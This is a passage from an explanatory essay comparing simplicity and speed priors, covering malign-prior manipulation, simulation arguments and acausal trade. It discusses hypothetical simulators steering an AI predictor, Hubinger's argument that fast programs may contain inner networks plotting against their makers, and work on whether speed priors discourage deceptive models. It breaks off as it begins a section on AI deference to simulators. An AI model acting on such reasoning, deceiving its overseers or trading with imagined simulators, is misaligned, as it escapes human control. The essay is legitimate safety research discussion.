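| Imitation in E, simulating all of H | 1,250 | 2^500 | 2^(−1250) | 2^(−1750) |
| Imitation in E, with shortcuts | 1,250 | 2^200 | 2^(−1250) | 2^(−1450) |

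All three imitations beat the real camera under the simplicity measure, but only the one with shortcuts does under the speed measure. The shortcuts still have to reproduce the data exactly. A simulation of the room around the camera would be fast, but the room's furniture and the memories of the people in it are products of H's history. E's inhabitants would have to learn these details, and nobody has shown that they could do so without computing most of that history.

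S, the cut-down simulation with a program of its own, has no outer universe to slow it down. Schmidhuber argues that if somebody runs all programs in the fastest way, the most likely instances of an observer depend on the fastest way of computing that observer. The observer can't tell whether the person running the programs is interested in it or it is an accidental by-product of some other search. An agent in S has no simulator inside its world to please. A program that rewards the agent for some act has counterparts of about the same length that punish it for that act. But S does change the value of helping others, because it contains nobody else.

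S is also less likely to outweigh H than its numbers suggest, because a real person's memories would fill far more than its 1,050 bits. If the agent's state were a billion bits long and S had to list them all, S would outweigh H only if H took more than about 2^1,000,000,000 steps. Whether computing a universe like ours takes that many steps depends on how the computation handles quantum mechanics.

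### Are speed measures malign too?

Xu hoped that a speed prior might reduce the problem. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, he points out that the inhabitants of another universe have to gain control of their universe, understand its laws and simulate other universes before they can manipulate the prior. Programs that work directly on the prediction might overtake them. But Xu also saw that a universe whose inhabitants evolve very quickly might still dominate, as E does in the example.

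He adds an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can contain slower ones. One quick way to sort pictures into categories is to search for a neural network that does it and then run that network. Requiring the network to be fast could lengthen the search so much that the whole program takes longer. The fastest program may therefore contain a network that wastes time, which it could use to plan something its makers didn't want.

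A long exchange on LessWrong was mainly about who would find good shortcuts for predicting our physics. Fast methods are unlikely to be short, because they consist of many special rules and approximations. If one needs 3,000 bits and runs in 2^50 steps, its weight is 2^(−3050). A universe of intelligent beings needs bits only for its own laws and the laws being imitated, because its inhabitants can discover the approximation by thinking. Even with 2^200 steps of evolution, the imitation in E has a higher weight, 2^(−1450).

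The other side replied that a speed prior also contains programs that only look for good approximations, and that "do science" is a shorter instruction than "do science, then betray whoever relies on you". Their opponents answered that a program that does science well enough is itself a reasoner with goals, so it may be just as dangerous. As Xu had argued, the betrayal also adds no bits to a program like E's.

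The sceptics also pointed out that a speed prior puts the simulators at a disadvantage. It favours a particular balance of accuracy and speed, so simulators lose weight if their model of our world is too slow or sacrifices too much accuracy. They would do best to match the predictor's own balance, which makes their task harder but not impossible. A steep enough penalty on computation time would rule out all reasoning, malign or otherwise, and how steep it has to be depends on how hard the world's physics is to compute.

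In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy rejects the idea that a speed prior removes the danger. Her newcomer in the chalk circle only estimates what kinds of civilization exist and what they are likely to want, which takes far less time than running the simulators' universe. She also warns against relying on a predictor being too weak to reason this way, because the protection disappears as predictors improve.

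Her objection is strong when applied to a predictor, whose beliefs may come from reasoning that runs much faster than the worlds it describes. It is weaker for an updateless agent that uses the speed measure to define how much each world counts. A simulation in D still has a weight of 2^(−1800), no matter how easily the agent can think about D.

A related dispute concerns neural network training, which resembles a search through programs for one that performs well. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a strong enough preference for programs that are both fast and simple would keep training from favouring deceptive ones. Even if this is right, it applies to programs that deceive in order to pass a test. The inhabitants of E aren't taking a test, and their weight comes from their universe's laws.

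### Simulations that cost their owners little

Matolcsi's 2024 essay makes an argument about simulators' budgets that doesn't depend on the length or speed of programs, and his *Probabilities are not the right concept* restates it with figures. Each species goes at most once through a millennium in which it either settles many planets or dies out. Planets catch only a little of their stars' energy, most planets have no life, and a millennium is a tiny part of a planet's history. Even during that millennium, only a small part of the planet's energy sustains minds that think about their situation. But a mature civilization could capture much of the usable energy in its galaxy. Matolcsi concludes that if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilization spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds that believe they are living through this millennium, the simulated minds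 vastly outweigh the real ones.

A rough calculation supports Matolcsi on the energy. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, a millennium is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime, and eight billion human brains use about a millionth of the power that sunlight brings to the Earth. The product is about 5 × 10^(−23), so even if every star had a species like ours, real minds in their decisive millennium would use only that fraction of all starlight. Matolcsi's two factors of a billionth multiply to 10^(−18), which is about 20,000 times as much. If a simulated mind took a million times as much energy as a brain, real minds would outnumber simulated ones, but only if every star had such a species. If one star in a million had one, simulated minds would outnumber real ones by about 20,000 to one.

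But the two billionths multiply only under some measures, because one is a share of resources and the other is a probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that all mature civilizations run these simulations, and that otherwise none do. If they do, simulated minds outnumber real ones by about 2 × 10^13 to 1. The counting measure gives more weight to possibilities with more copies, so it gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 in favor of being simulated. If each possibility instead keeps a fixed weight and divides it among its observers, the probability of being simulated stays at about one in a billion. Matolcsi leans towards the counting measure on such questions, and his argument depends on it here. It wouldn't if the billionth were the proportion of civilizations that run simulations, in a universe with many billions of civilizations.

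The length of the program needed to locate a mind could also change the result. Matolcsi concedes that the real millennium may have an unusually short description, which would give the people in it extra weight. In reply to a comment, he suggests that a program might find him by defining temperature, finding the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which he believes humans created, and counting off the years and kilometres from there. Since 10^(−18) is about 2^(−60), the real people outweigh the simulated ones if simulated minds get weight in proportion to the resources they use and a program of fewer than 60 bits can pick out the real people of our millennium. Matolcsi expects the rest of space and time to hold so much more weight than the real millennium that turning a small part of it into simulations would still be enough for the simulated people to outweigh the real ones, but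 nobody can check this without knowing the shortest program that picks out the real people.

If the universe is infinite, the claim that there are more simulated minds than real ones is undefined, as Matolcsi says, because both are infinite in number. In that case he has to use a measure over moments of experience, so his argument replaces the simplicity measure only if the universe is finite.

Everything we know about stars and energy comes from observations that simulators might have invented. The argument still holds as a conditional claim that if the world is as it appears, most minds like ours are simulated. Someone who accepts this conclusion has less reason to trust the premises, but still has reason to think that either the world is not as it appears or we are simulated.

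### Would the simulations contain one mind?

Matolcsi further argues that most of these simulations would be short and contain only one mind. Simulators are not equally interested in everything people do, so computing the whole Earth to study one person's ideas would be wasteful. He assumes that they use about as much computing power on small simulations of interesting moments as on simulations of the whole Earth.

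Matolcsi applies this to people who are thinking about whether they are in a simulation. Few people on Earth ever do so, and then only briefly, but simulators might be very interested in what they conclude. Suppose such thoughts fill one in ten million of the moments in whole-Earth simulations and one in a hundred of those in one-mind simulations. If computing power is split equally between the two kinds, with each mind needing the same amount, anyone having such thoughts is 100,000 times as likely to be in a one-mind simulation as in a whole-Earth one. This does not apply to a person relaxing on a beach, whose chance of being in a one-mind simulation Matolcsi puts below 50 per cent. His estimate of what kind of world he is in therefore changes from minute to minute.

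This argument depends heavily on the equal split. If simulators devoted only a millionth as many resources to one-mind simulations as to whole Earths, the odds in the example would fall from 100,000 to 1 to about 1 to 10. One-mind simulations also depend on the larger ones, because a believable person needs a past. Matolcsi allows for this. He thinks he is probably in a branch of a whole-Earth simulation, which supplied his memories. The simulators would copy him many times whenever he started thinking about simulation, run the copies separately, then stop all but one and merge it back into the main simulation. The simulated Earth draws on the same resources, but the amount it needs doesn't grow with the number of branches.

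### What a speed measure does to the count

A speed measure gives little protection against Matolcsi's simulators if they live in our own universe. Suppose that our descendants simulate us when the universe is 100 times its present age, and that the time needed to compute a universe grows in proportion to its age. The program then has to run 100 times as long to reach the simulations as to reach the original people, which is a penalty of less than 7 bits. If simulated people are as easy to locate as real ones, a hundred simulated copies of each person would offset this penalty.

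Simulators in D are at a much greater disadvantage. A copy of the agent at an ordinary place in D, which takes 300 bits to locate, has a weight of 2^(−1800), compared with 2^(−1700) for the original in H. D's inhabitants would need to run 2^100 copies, about 10^30, to match the original's weight. Under a speed measure, the most important simulators are therefore closer to H.

Even when simulated copies have most of the weight, they don't necessarily determine what the agent should do, because V(π) multiplies each weight by what is at stake. Suppose an original and a million simulated copies all have equal weight. Each copy is alone in its simulation, so its decision affects only itself, while the original's decision affects a billion people. If each person affected counts the same, the original's decision matters a thousand times as much as all the copies' decisions together.

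Matolcsi reaches the same conclusion about his own life. He thinks there is a decent chance that his simulators will thank him with a message in the sky when he finishes writing, but he would turn down a $100 bet on it. If he is about to be switched off, the money is worthless, and if he is in an unsimulated world, he can use it to protect humanity's future. Some simulations could be very large, or could offer rewards in the simulators' universe, but he thinks the unsimulated universes are larger still. This reasoning works for someone who wants to do as much good as possible, but he says he has no really good answer for people who care mainly about themselves.

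### Does a speed measure fit our world?

If a speed measure describes which worlds are likely to be real, it should make our world look fairly typical. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber predicts from his own version of the measure that our universe will not get many times older than it is now, that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, and that everything that appears random comes from a fast program.

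Schmidhuber's prediction about randomness applies to beta decay, in which a neutron breaks up at a moment that physicists consider unpredictable. If he is right, a short, fast generator of random-looking numbers determines these moments, and decays in widely separated places follow a common pattern. He expects the same of measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even when the particles are far apart. In 2000 he acknowledged that there was no evidence for this and suggested that nobody had looked systematically.

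The prediction depends on the fact that Schmidhuber's prior counts program length twice. Suppose that the generator adds 100 bits to the program, which divides its weight by 2^200 under this prior. The combined weight of worlds with k truly random events falls by a factor of about 2^k, so the generator has the advantage after a few hundred events, and a universe has far more than that. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, the combined weight of the worlds with truly random events hardly falls at all, while the generator still divides the program's weight by 2^100. Their prior therefore favours true randomness, and a discovery that beta decay follows no pattern would count against Schmidhuber's prior alone. It may be impossible to show that there is no pattern. As Schmidhuber notes, the second billion binary digits of π look random although a very short program produces them, and there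 is no known limit on how long a search for the pattern would take.

The prediction about the universe's duration follows from the algorithm FAST, which runs all programs in phases. Each phase has half the weight of the one before and allows twice as many steps, so the chance that the universe's history extends into the next phase is at most ½. If each moment takes about equally long to compute, the chance that the universe lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n). Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, when the universe will be about 7,000 times its present age. Under Schmidhuber's bound, the chance that it lasts that long is at most about 1 in 7,000.

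Schmidhuber admits that nobody can verify this. The universe's past provides only a weak test. The universe has doubled in age almost 60 times since it was one second old, but nobody could have existed early on to bet against the doublings, so our being here is little evidence of how likely they were. He also makes an exception for early states that are much harder to compute than later ones.

A large universe with simple laws can have more weight than a small one, even under a speed measure. Our universe has at least 10^22 stars, so a program that computed only the solar system might save a factor of 10^22 in time, or about 73 bits. But it would have to describe the young solar system directly and supply fake light from all the other stars, which probably takes more than 73 bits. The size of our universe is a common objection to speed measures, but it is weak evidence for or against them.

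Quantum mechanics is a harder test. A general state of n qubits, the units of a quantum computer, takes 2^n numbers to write down, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to predict what a large quantum computer will do. Suppose H's program handles quantum computers by tracking all these numbers. Since H takes 2^400 steps anyway, a perfect machine with 100 qubits makes no noticeable difference. A perfect machine with 1,000 qubits raises the total to at least 2^1000 steps and cuts H's weight by a factor of at least 2^600. A slightly longer program for an otherwise identical world in which such machines break down would keep almost all the weight. On these figures, a speed measure predicts that quantum computers will fail beyond a certain size. Schmidhuber accepts that adiabatic machines and some others that simulate quantum systems may work well, but he expects universal machines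 able to break codes to fail, because they would need too many computational resources.

By the end of 2025, quantum processors were performing tasks that are hard for ordinary computers. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes experiments that help researchers check how processors perform on such tasks. A team at Google suggests that these experiments might help infer the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance data. The overview also discusses simulating fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons, in a simplified model of materials that become superconducting at unusually high temperatures.

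These results don't contradict Schmidhuber's prediction, because he made an exception for simulations of quantum systems. But they do challenge his reason for the prediction, since accurately simulating a strongly entangled system can be as hard for an ordinary computer as breaking a code, and a speed measure takes no account of what a computation is for. His reasoning could still hold, because "hard" means hard by known methods, and someone may find a faster one. Also, if a universe already takes 2^400 steps to compute, that is more than enough to include today's quantum machines. A large, accurate code-breaking machine would be a much more severe test.

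The problem also arises for ordinary matter outside laboratories. A gram of matter contains more than 10^22 particles, so if our universe's program tracks quantum states exactly and no shortcut exists, computing a general state of that gram could take something like 2^(10^22) steps. A program that listed the billion bits of the agent's state would then have far more weight than the agent's copy in the real universe. The agent would have to conclude that it was an isolated mind with memories of a world that never existed. Matolcsi notes that someone in this position couldn't predict anything they would see next. Anyone who believes in a speed measure therefore has to hope that nature uses shortcuts. Schmidhuber does, suggesting that a step-by-step process may underlie our universe and that the wave equation of quantum mechanics only approximates it.

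A defender could reply that a quantum universe contains exponentially many branches, each with its own observers, so the weight per observer needn't fall. This reply might work for the branching of the world at large, but not for a quantum computer, because its interfering paths contain no observers.

### Belief and care

Suppose a perfect 1,000-qubit machine finds the prime factors of an enormous number. Someone who treats weights as beliefs about which world is real, and was undecided between a speed measure and the simplicity measure, should now give up the speed measure almost entirely, since it gave this event a much lower probability than the simplicity measure did. They could keep the speed measure by deciding that the machine is fake, because a simplified simulation could choose the primes first, multiply them, and show the machine "finding" them, which takes hardly any time. But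 this works only if no observation is allowed to count against the speed measure.

If the weights express how much an agent cares about each world, a working quantum computer doesn't show that they are wrong. It suggests that the agent may be in a world it cares little about, and an updateless agent does not change its weights in response. When such an agent chooses what to do after seeing a large quantum computer work, it gives most weight to the fast worlds in which somebody faked the result. It will therefore keep betting against quantum computers and keep losing money in any slow world where they work. Dai's bettor who cares only about universe B is in the same position and, by their own values, makes no mistake.

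A conflict with the agent's other values can still count against the measure. For example, under a speed measure, one of two equally happy strangers matters less if the physics around that stranger takes longer to compute.

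## Which distant agents are worth trading with under each measure?

An agent that cares less about a stranger in a slow world will also give up less in exchange for a favour done there. Every measure determines the terms of acausal trade in this way. But if two agents use the same measure, it doesn't affect whether they can both gain from trading.

### Where the gains come from

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a hypothetical reality with two universes, one ruled by a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and the other by a king who wants as many staples as possible. Each has 100 tons of steel. For every ton the queen turns into staples, she loses exactly as much as the king gains, so neither can gain unless the other loses.

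Suppose the king's universe has four times the weight of the queen's, and both of them accept this. A ton in her universe then counts as 1 and a ton in his as 4, so they have 100 + 400 = 500 units of value to divide. If the queen makes a ton of staples instead of paperclips, she loses 1 unit and the king gains 1. He can offset her loss exactly by making a quarter of a ton of paperclips, and any other amount would leave one of them worse off than not trading. The same is true of any two agents who share a measure, can make either good equally well, and have linear values, meaning that the thousandth ton of their good is worth as much to them as the first.

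The king and queen could both gain if his steel were better suited to paperclips and hers to staples. But if a ton of steel made either three boxes of paperclips or one box of staples in both universes, they would again have nothing to trade. A universe's weight multiplies the value of everything made there by the same number, so it can't create or remove a comparative advantage.

Some advantages make trade less worthwhile. The queen may not know exactly what kind of staples the king wants, so she is worse at helping him than at helping herself. Oesterheld also considers monarchs who become more efficient at making a product as they make more of it. Each then does best by making only one product, and they gain nothing by compromising.

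Diminishing returns can make trade worthwhile even between agents with equal skills. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of value from each unit of resources that anyone spends on her goals. Bob gets √(2x) from x units spent on his goals in one place, so the first units spent in each place help him most. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and he spends 2 on hers, she gets 9 + 2 = 11 and he gets √2 + √6, or about 3.86.

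If Bob's world had 100 times the weight of Alice's, he would lose far too much by giving up 2 units. He could give 0.03 units instead. He would then lose 0.95 (in units of value in Alice's world) and gain 1.41, while Alice would give 1 and get 3. As with the steel, the weights change how much he should give.

### The price of a favour

To see how the terms of trade depend on the weights, suppose the home world and a distant world each have one unit of resources. Each world can make either 1 unit of its own agent's good or 3 units of the other agent's. Both agents have linear values, and both give the distant world m times the weight of the home world.

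If the home agent gives everything, it loses 1 and the distant agent gains 3. The distant agent then gives back a fraction f of its own resources, which costs it m × f and brings the home agent 3 × m × f. The home agent gains if 3mf is greater than 1, and the distant agent gains if mf is less than 3. A deal therefore exists when f lies between

1/(3m) and 3/m.

For m = 4 this is between 1/12 and 3/4. The agents still have to choose a point in that range without communicating. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the *Nash bargaining solution*, the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, because it is simple and follows from plausible axioms. In this case the solution is f = 5/12, which gives the home agent 5 instead of 1 and the distant agent 5⅓ instead of 4.

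Both agents could instead maximize the same weighted sum of their values. Treutlein shows that any deal that can't be improved for everyone must have this form, and Oesterheld recommends it, but the sum needs the right weights. With equal weights, each world should use all its resources for the other agent's values, because this raises the value of the home world's resources from 1 to 3 and the distant world's from 4 to 12. The distant agent then gets 3, which is less than the 4 it could have had alone. Oesterheld raises the same problem with a beggar and a millionaire. If a compromise counts their preferences equally, the millionaire gives up half his resources for little in return.

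The agents can avoid this by counting the distant agent's value three times as much as the home agent's. Every use of the distant world's resources then adds 12 to the sum, so the sum no longer determines how much the distant agent should give. The agents still need something like the Nash solution to settle that.

Now suppose m is 2^100. The home agent can get at most 3 parts in 2^100 of the distant world. Because that world is so heavy, this is worth up to 9 to the home agent, which gave up 1. Dai's proposal to trade local influence for influence in larger universes relies on such exchange rates. For the distant agent, however, the home world is worth at most 3 parts in 2^100 of what it already has. If finding the home agent, predicting what it will do and producing the good it wants takes more than that, the distant agent will not trade.

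A tiny fraction of a large world may still contain a lot of resources. If the distant agent controlled as much ordinary matter as the observable universe contains, about 10^53 kilograms, 3 parts in 2^100 would be roughly three times the mass of the Moon. There may also be a great many light worlds. If 2^100 of them were available to trade with, their combined measure would equal the distant world's, so its agent might adopt a general policy towards light worlds even if it lacked the resources to study each one.

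### Partners under the simplicity and speed measures

In the running example, the simplicity measure gives D, the distant world with the 900-bit program, 2^100 times the weight of H. D's inhabitants are therefore the partners who can offer the most, but they should give the home agent very little in return. Under a speed measure that counts length once, H has 2^100 times the weight of D. D's inhabitants would then give up all of D for a few parts in 2^100 of H, and the home agent would have to consider whether the trade was worth the effort.

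Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, which counts length twice, H and D have equal weight, which is the best case for a trade between them. If each world can make 3 units of the other's good for every unit of its own, both agents can make only the other's good and end up with 3 units of their own good instead of 1.

E, the small universe whose inhabitants evolve within 2^200 steps, has more weight than H under all these measures. It has 2^50 times H's weight under the simplicity measure, 2^250 times under the speed measure that counts length once, and 2^300 times under Schmidhuber's. S also has more weight than H under both speed measures, but it contains only a copy of the home agent, which has the same values and makes the same choices, so the home agent can take S into account when choosing a policy but has no one there to trade with.

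These figures assume that every world has equal resources. If D had 1,000 times as much as H, the home agent would gain 1,000 times as much from each fraction of D it obtained, so m should be weight multiplied by size. A vast world with a short program is then an even more valuable trading partner under the simplicity measure. Under a speed measure, size gives less of an advantage, because computing twice as much matter usually takes at least twice as many steps, which at least halves the world's weight.

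The partners that matter most under the simplicity measure can be the hardest to check. A prediction good enough for trade might require the home agent to simulate D, and, as with the malign prior argument, nothing in H can run D's program far enough. D's inhabitants have no reason to do their part of the trade if the home agent's guess about D doesn't depend on what they do.

D's inhabitants may have less difficulty predicting the home agent. A fraction 3/2^100 of D's 2^600 steps is about 3 × 2^500 steps, far more than the 2^400 that H needs, although most of those steps only move D's particles around and can't be used for calculation. Even if D's inhabitants knew exactly what the home agent would do, the trade might still fail because the home agent also has to predict them. People who hoped to trade with an AI in another world so that it would spare the humans there would face the same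 difficulty. The home agent could try to reason about D's inhabitants without simulating them, but it would then need some reason to think its conclusions match their behaviour.

### When the agents use different measures

Let a be the weight of the distant world compared with the home world, according to the home agent, and let b be the weight of the home world compared with the distant world, according to the distant agent. Each world makes 1 unit of its own agent's good or c units of the other's. If the home agent gives a fraction x of its world and the distant agent gives a fraction y, then

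- the home agent gains c × a × y and loses x;
- the distant agent gains c × b × x and loses y.

Both come out ahead if y/x lies between 1/(ca) and cb. Such a ratio exists only if

c² × a × b > 1.

If the agents share a measure, a is m and b is 1/m, so their product is 1 and the condition is c > 1. This is why the weights didn't matter to the king and queen, who had c = 1. The weights also multiply to 1 if the first agent helps a second, the second helps a third and the third helps the first. If the agents use different measures, ab can be larger or smaller than 1, so the weights can create or destroy gains from trade.

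The simplicity measure gives D 2^150 times the weight of S, while the speed measure that counts length once gives S 2^350 times the weight of D. The table shows how much better each world must be at making the other agent's good than at making its own before both agents can gain.

| Agent in S uses | Agent in D uses | a (D compared with S) | b (S compared with D) | Both can gain if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
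| Simplicity | Simplicity | 2^150 | 2^(−150) | 1 |
| Speed | Speed | 2^(−350) | 2^350 | 1 |
| Simplicity | Speed | 2^150 | 2^350 | 2^(−250) |
| Speed | Simplicity | 2^(−350) | 2^(−150) | 2^250 |

If the agent in S uses the simplicity measure and the agent in D uses the speed measure, each cares far more about the other's world than about its own. They can swap whole worlds with c = 1, and each will value what it gains far more than what it gives up. If each uses the other's measure instead, each cares almost only about its own world, and no plausible comparative advantage is large enough for a deal.

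Since S holds a copy of the home agent, the agent follows the same policy in S and H. The swap still works because a home agent that uses the simplicity measure also gives D 2^100 times the weight of H, and an agent in D that uses the speed measure gives H 2^100 times the weight of D.

S is tiny and D is vast, but this affects only the terms of the trade. If D had 2^400 times the resources of S, the agent in D would no longer give up all of D for all of S. It would give up at most one part in 2^50 of D, which the agent in S would still consider an excellent deal. The 2^400 raises a and lowers b by the same factor, so it cancels in their product.

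Agents can also agree on the weights of worlds but disagree on the weights of places within them. Suppose D's agent uses UDASSA, which gives an object at the exact centre of H as much weight as 2^240 objects at ordinary places, while the home agent weights all objects in H equally. The home agent can then offer D's agent the use of the centre and give up almost nothing by its own measure. If the home agent also used UDASSA, it would value the centre just as highly, and this gain from trade would disappear.

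Measures with a limit on running time lead to stranger terms of trade. A home agent that gives weight only to worlds that finish within 2^200 steps gives H no weight, so it would hand over everything in H for the smallest favour in E. An agent in E that uses the same limit would give nothing in return for goods made in H.

The counting measure also belongs here, because two agents who each count copies of themselves do not share a measure. H contains the home agent, but D contains it only if somebody there simulates it. A home agent that strictly follows the rule therefore ignores what happens in D until D's inhabitants run copies of it. If H has one copy and D has 2^40, a is 2^40. But if H contains no copies of D's agent, b is zero and no trade is possible, whatever c is. The distant agents worth trading with are those who run copies of the home agent and are simulated in the home world.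 If the agents instead count every mind once, they share a measure, and m is the ratio of the two populations.

If the weights represent how real the worlds are, at most one of the two agents is right that it gained from such a trade. If they represent how much each agent cares about each world, both agents get more of what they want, like Dai's bettor on universe B and the conventional bettor who takes the other side.

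Such pairs of agents may be rare, because evolution probably selects against creatures that think their own world hardly matters and so neglect their surroundings. An AI that adopted its measure for theoretical reasons would not have faced this selection, but it would still need a partner whose measure favoured the AI's world over the partner's own.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Acausal trade usually requires each agent to predict the other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which Oesterheld originally called multiverse-wide superrationality, relies on the agents' similarity instead. Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose whether to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. Taking the money makes a player $5 richer than giving, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 (19 × $2) if everyone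 gives and only $5 if everyone takes. Because the players think alike, one player's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too.

When Hofstadter tried this sort of game on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, since one player's choice has no effect on the others. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if the players are similar enough. Oesterheld applies the evidential reasoning to a universe, or many universes, containing vast numbers of agents who think about these questions as we do. If we promote the values of agents elsewhere whenever this takes little away from our own goals, that is evidence that others are promoting ours. The agents we help need not be able to help us, because others whom we can't help may be able to.

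This avoids having to run D inside H, but an agent still has to predict what similar agents in different circumstances will do if it cooperates, and they have to predict the same about it. Treutlein therefore sees no principled distinction between this kind of cooperation and acausal trade.

Oesterheld calculates when agents do better by cooperating. Suppose each of n agents can either produce a benefit B for itself or a benefit G for each of k agents chosen at random, and they all make the same choice. If they help, each agent expects to receive n × (k/n) × G = kG, so helping is better when kG is greater than B. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents or on any preference for one's own values.

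This calculation counts every agent equally, whatever world it lives in. Oesterheld does not weight worlds by program length or running time. With such weights, an agent expects to receive kG times the average weight of the worlds but gives up B times the weight of its own world. If k = 1, B = 1 and G = 3, an agent loses by cooperating if its world has more than three times the average weight.

In a group of eleven worlds, each with half the weight of the one before, the heaviest has about 5.5 times the average weight, so its agent drops out. This lowers the average weight of the remaining worlds, which gives the agent in the next heaviest world a reason to drop out too. After six departures only the five lightest worlds are left. The heaviest of these has about 2.6 times their average weight, so its agent stays. The agents in the heavier worlds would also stay if, instead of cooperating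 on equal terms, they could give a smaller share of their resources, as in the trade at m = 2^100.

In Treutlein's model, each universe is a player whose type specifies its values and what it can do. With enough players, what an agent does for itself in its own universe is negligible compared with what everybody else does. Under the simplicity measure, a large number of players isn't enough. A million worlds that each have 2^(−100) of H's weight add up to about 2^(−80) of it, and no amount of correlation with their inhabitants would justify a noticeable sacrifice in H. To justify one, the home agent would need similar agents in worlds whose combined weight was large.

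If that combined weight is large enough, even a weak correlation is enough to make helping worthwhile. Suppose an agent's decision to help raises the probability that agents with different values also help by 0.1 percentage points, and the probability that agents with the same values do so by 0.2 points. Each agent who helps produces 3 units for those with other values instead of 1 for its own side. Helping then gains 0.001 × 3 for each unit of weight on the other side and loses 0.002 × 1 for each unit on the agent's own side, so it is worthwhile if the other side has more than two-thirds as much weight. Halving both correlations doesn't change this threshold, but a different measure might reverse the result by moving weight from one side to the other.

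### What happens when each side favours its own kind

Treutlein's players start from a common prior over types and then update on their own type. Each player may therefore think its own type is more common than the other player thinks it is. If two types each assign probability p to meeting their own type, a and b in the condition for trade are both (1 − p)/p, so their product is below 1 when p is above one-half. With linear values, trade would then require c to exceed p/(1 − p).

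With diminishing returns, the agents can gain even if c = 1, but how much they gain depends on how fast the returns diminish. Treutlein works out two cases, in which value grows with either the square root or the logarithm of the resources spent. The figures below follow from his formulas for the Nash bargaining solution, assuming a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
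|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, the gain from trade shrinks roughly as the square of the other type's probability. As that probability falls, the other type becomes less likely to exist, and each type also spends less on the other. Stuart Armstrong pointed out this "double decrease" in 2017. At a probability of 25 per cent, each type spends only a tenth of its resources on the other.

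With logarithmic returns, trade remains worthwhile at much lower probabilities of the other type, but not at the ratios in the running example. Trade stops once the other type's probability multiplied by the amount of resources falls below 1, because spending even the first unit on its values is then no longer worthwhile. With a billion units, the threshold is a probability of one in a billion. An agent that gave the other side a weight of 2^(−100) would need more than 2^100 units to trade.

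Treutlein regards the common prior as a starting point and warns that relaxing it could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. The swap between D and S shows that relaxing it can also increase the gains. He mentions that an agent gains more from trade if it thinks the other type more likely, but works through only the opposite case, which he finds more plausible. The prior is over types and does not come from program lengths, so the model leaves open which measure the agents should use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on evidential cooperation says the topic is not currently one of the organization's research priorities.

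### Agreeing before knowing one's world

An updateless agent chooses its policy by its original weights, so it may accept a compromise that turns out badly in the world it finds itself in. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents who will each get control of a cake machine. The first likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send itself some cake or send the other 20 per cent more, but they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes.

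If the two agents agree to maximize the sum of their values, the first agent gets all the cake when the machine makes strawberry. It sends itself one cake, worth 2, and gets 1.2 cakes from the other agent, worth 2.4, for a total of 4.4. When the machine makes vanilla, it gets nothing. Without the agreement, it would get 2 from strawberry or 1 from vanilla. If the flavors are equally likely, the agreement is worth 2.2 on average and going alone is worth 1.5, so both agents should accept. An agent who learned before deciding that the machine makes vanilla would have no reason to accept, which is why Oesterheld thinks agents should commit themselves before finding out.

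The agreement works only if the two chances are not too unequal. Suppose strawberry and vanilla are two different worlds, and the strawberry world has a share s of the weight. The first agent gains from the agreement if 4.4s is greater than 2s + (1 − s), so s must be above about 0.29. The second agent gains only if the vanilla world's share is also above about 0.29. Under the simplicity measure, if one world's program is one bit longer than the other's, that world has a third of the weight and both agents still gain. If its program is two bits longer, it has only a fifth, and the agent who hoped for its flavour refuses. Agents in worlds as unequal as H and D would need different terms.

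This affects the most ambitious version of the idea, in which superintelligent agents throughout reality all replace their own values with a common average. Some of these agents may not do better by joining. A strong agent might agree to count weak agents equally, as insurance against having been weak itself, but only if it gives enough weight to the worlds in which it is weak. Otherwise the average has to take weight into account, as it did when the distant agent's value counted three times as much as the home agent's.

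A subgroup might also do better by itself. Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no group of agents can make all its members better off by leaving. He proves that a stable compromise always exists if the agents' values add up across worlds and a departing group expects the worst response the others could make while still bargaining efficiently among themselves. If the group instead expects the others to go back to serving their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

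Suppose that D has a neighbour in the list of programs, a world with equal weight and the complementary comparative advantage. The two can swap everything and end up with 3 units each instead of 1. Adding H would bring them at most a few parts in 2^100 more, so they would have reason to leave it out if dealing with it took more resources than that. The home agent would have better prospects with worlds whose programs are also around 1,000 bits long, because their inhabitants could benefit from trading a whole world for a whole world.

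## When should an AI defer to those who might be simulating it?

Agents who cannot communicate can trade only if they predict each other, and one way to predict an AI is to run a copy of it. If the AI can't tell whether it is the copy or the original, the simulator can also give the original a reason to act a certain way by rewarding the copy for acting that way. Unlike the simulators in the malign prior argument, who mislead a predictor, these simulators want the AI to understand what they would like it to do.

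Rolf Nelson suggested using this against a hostile AI in 2007, on the SL4 message board. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions it briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture".

### A reward for sparing people

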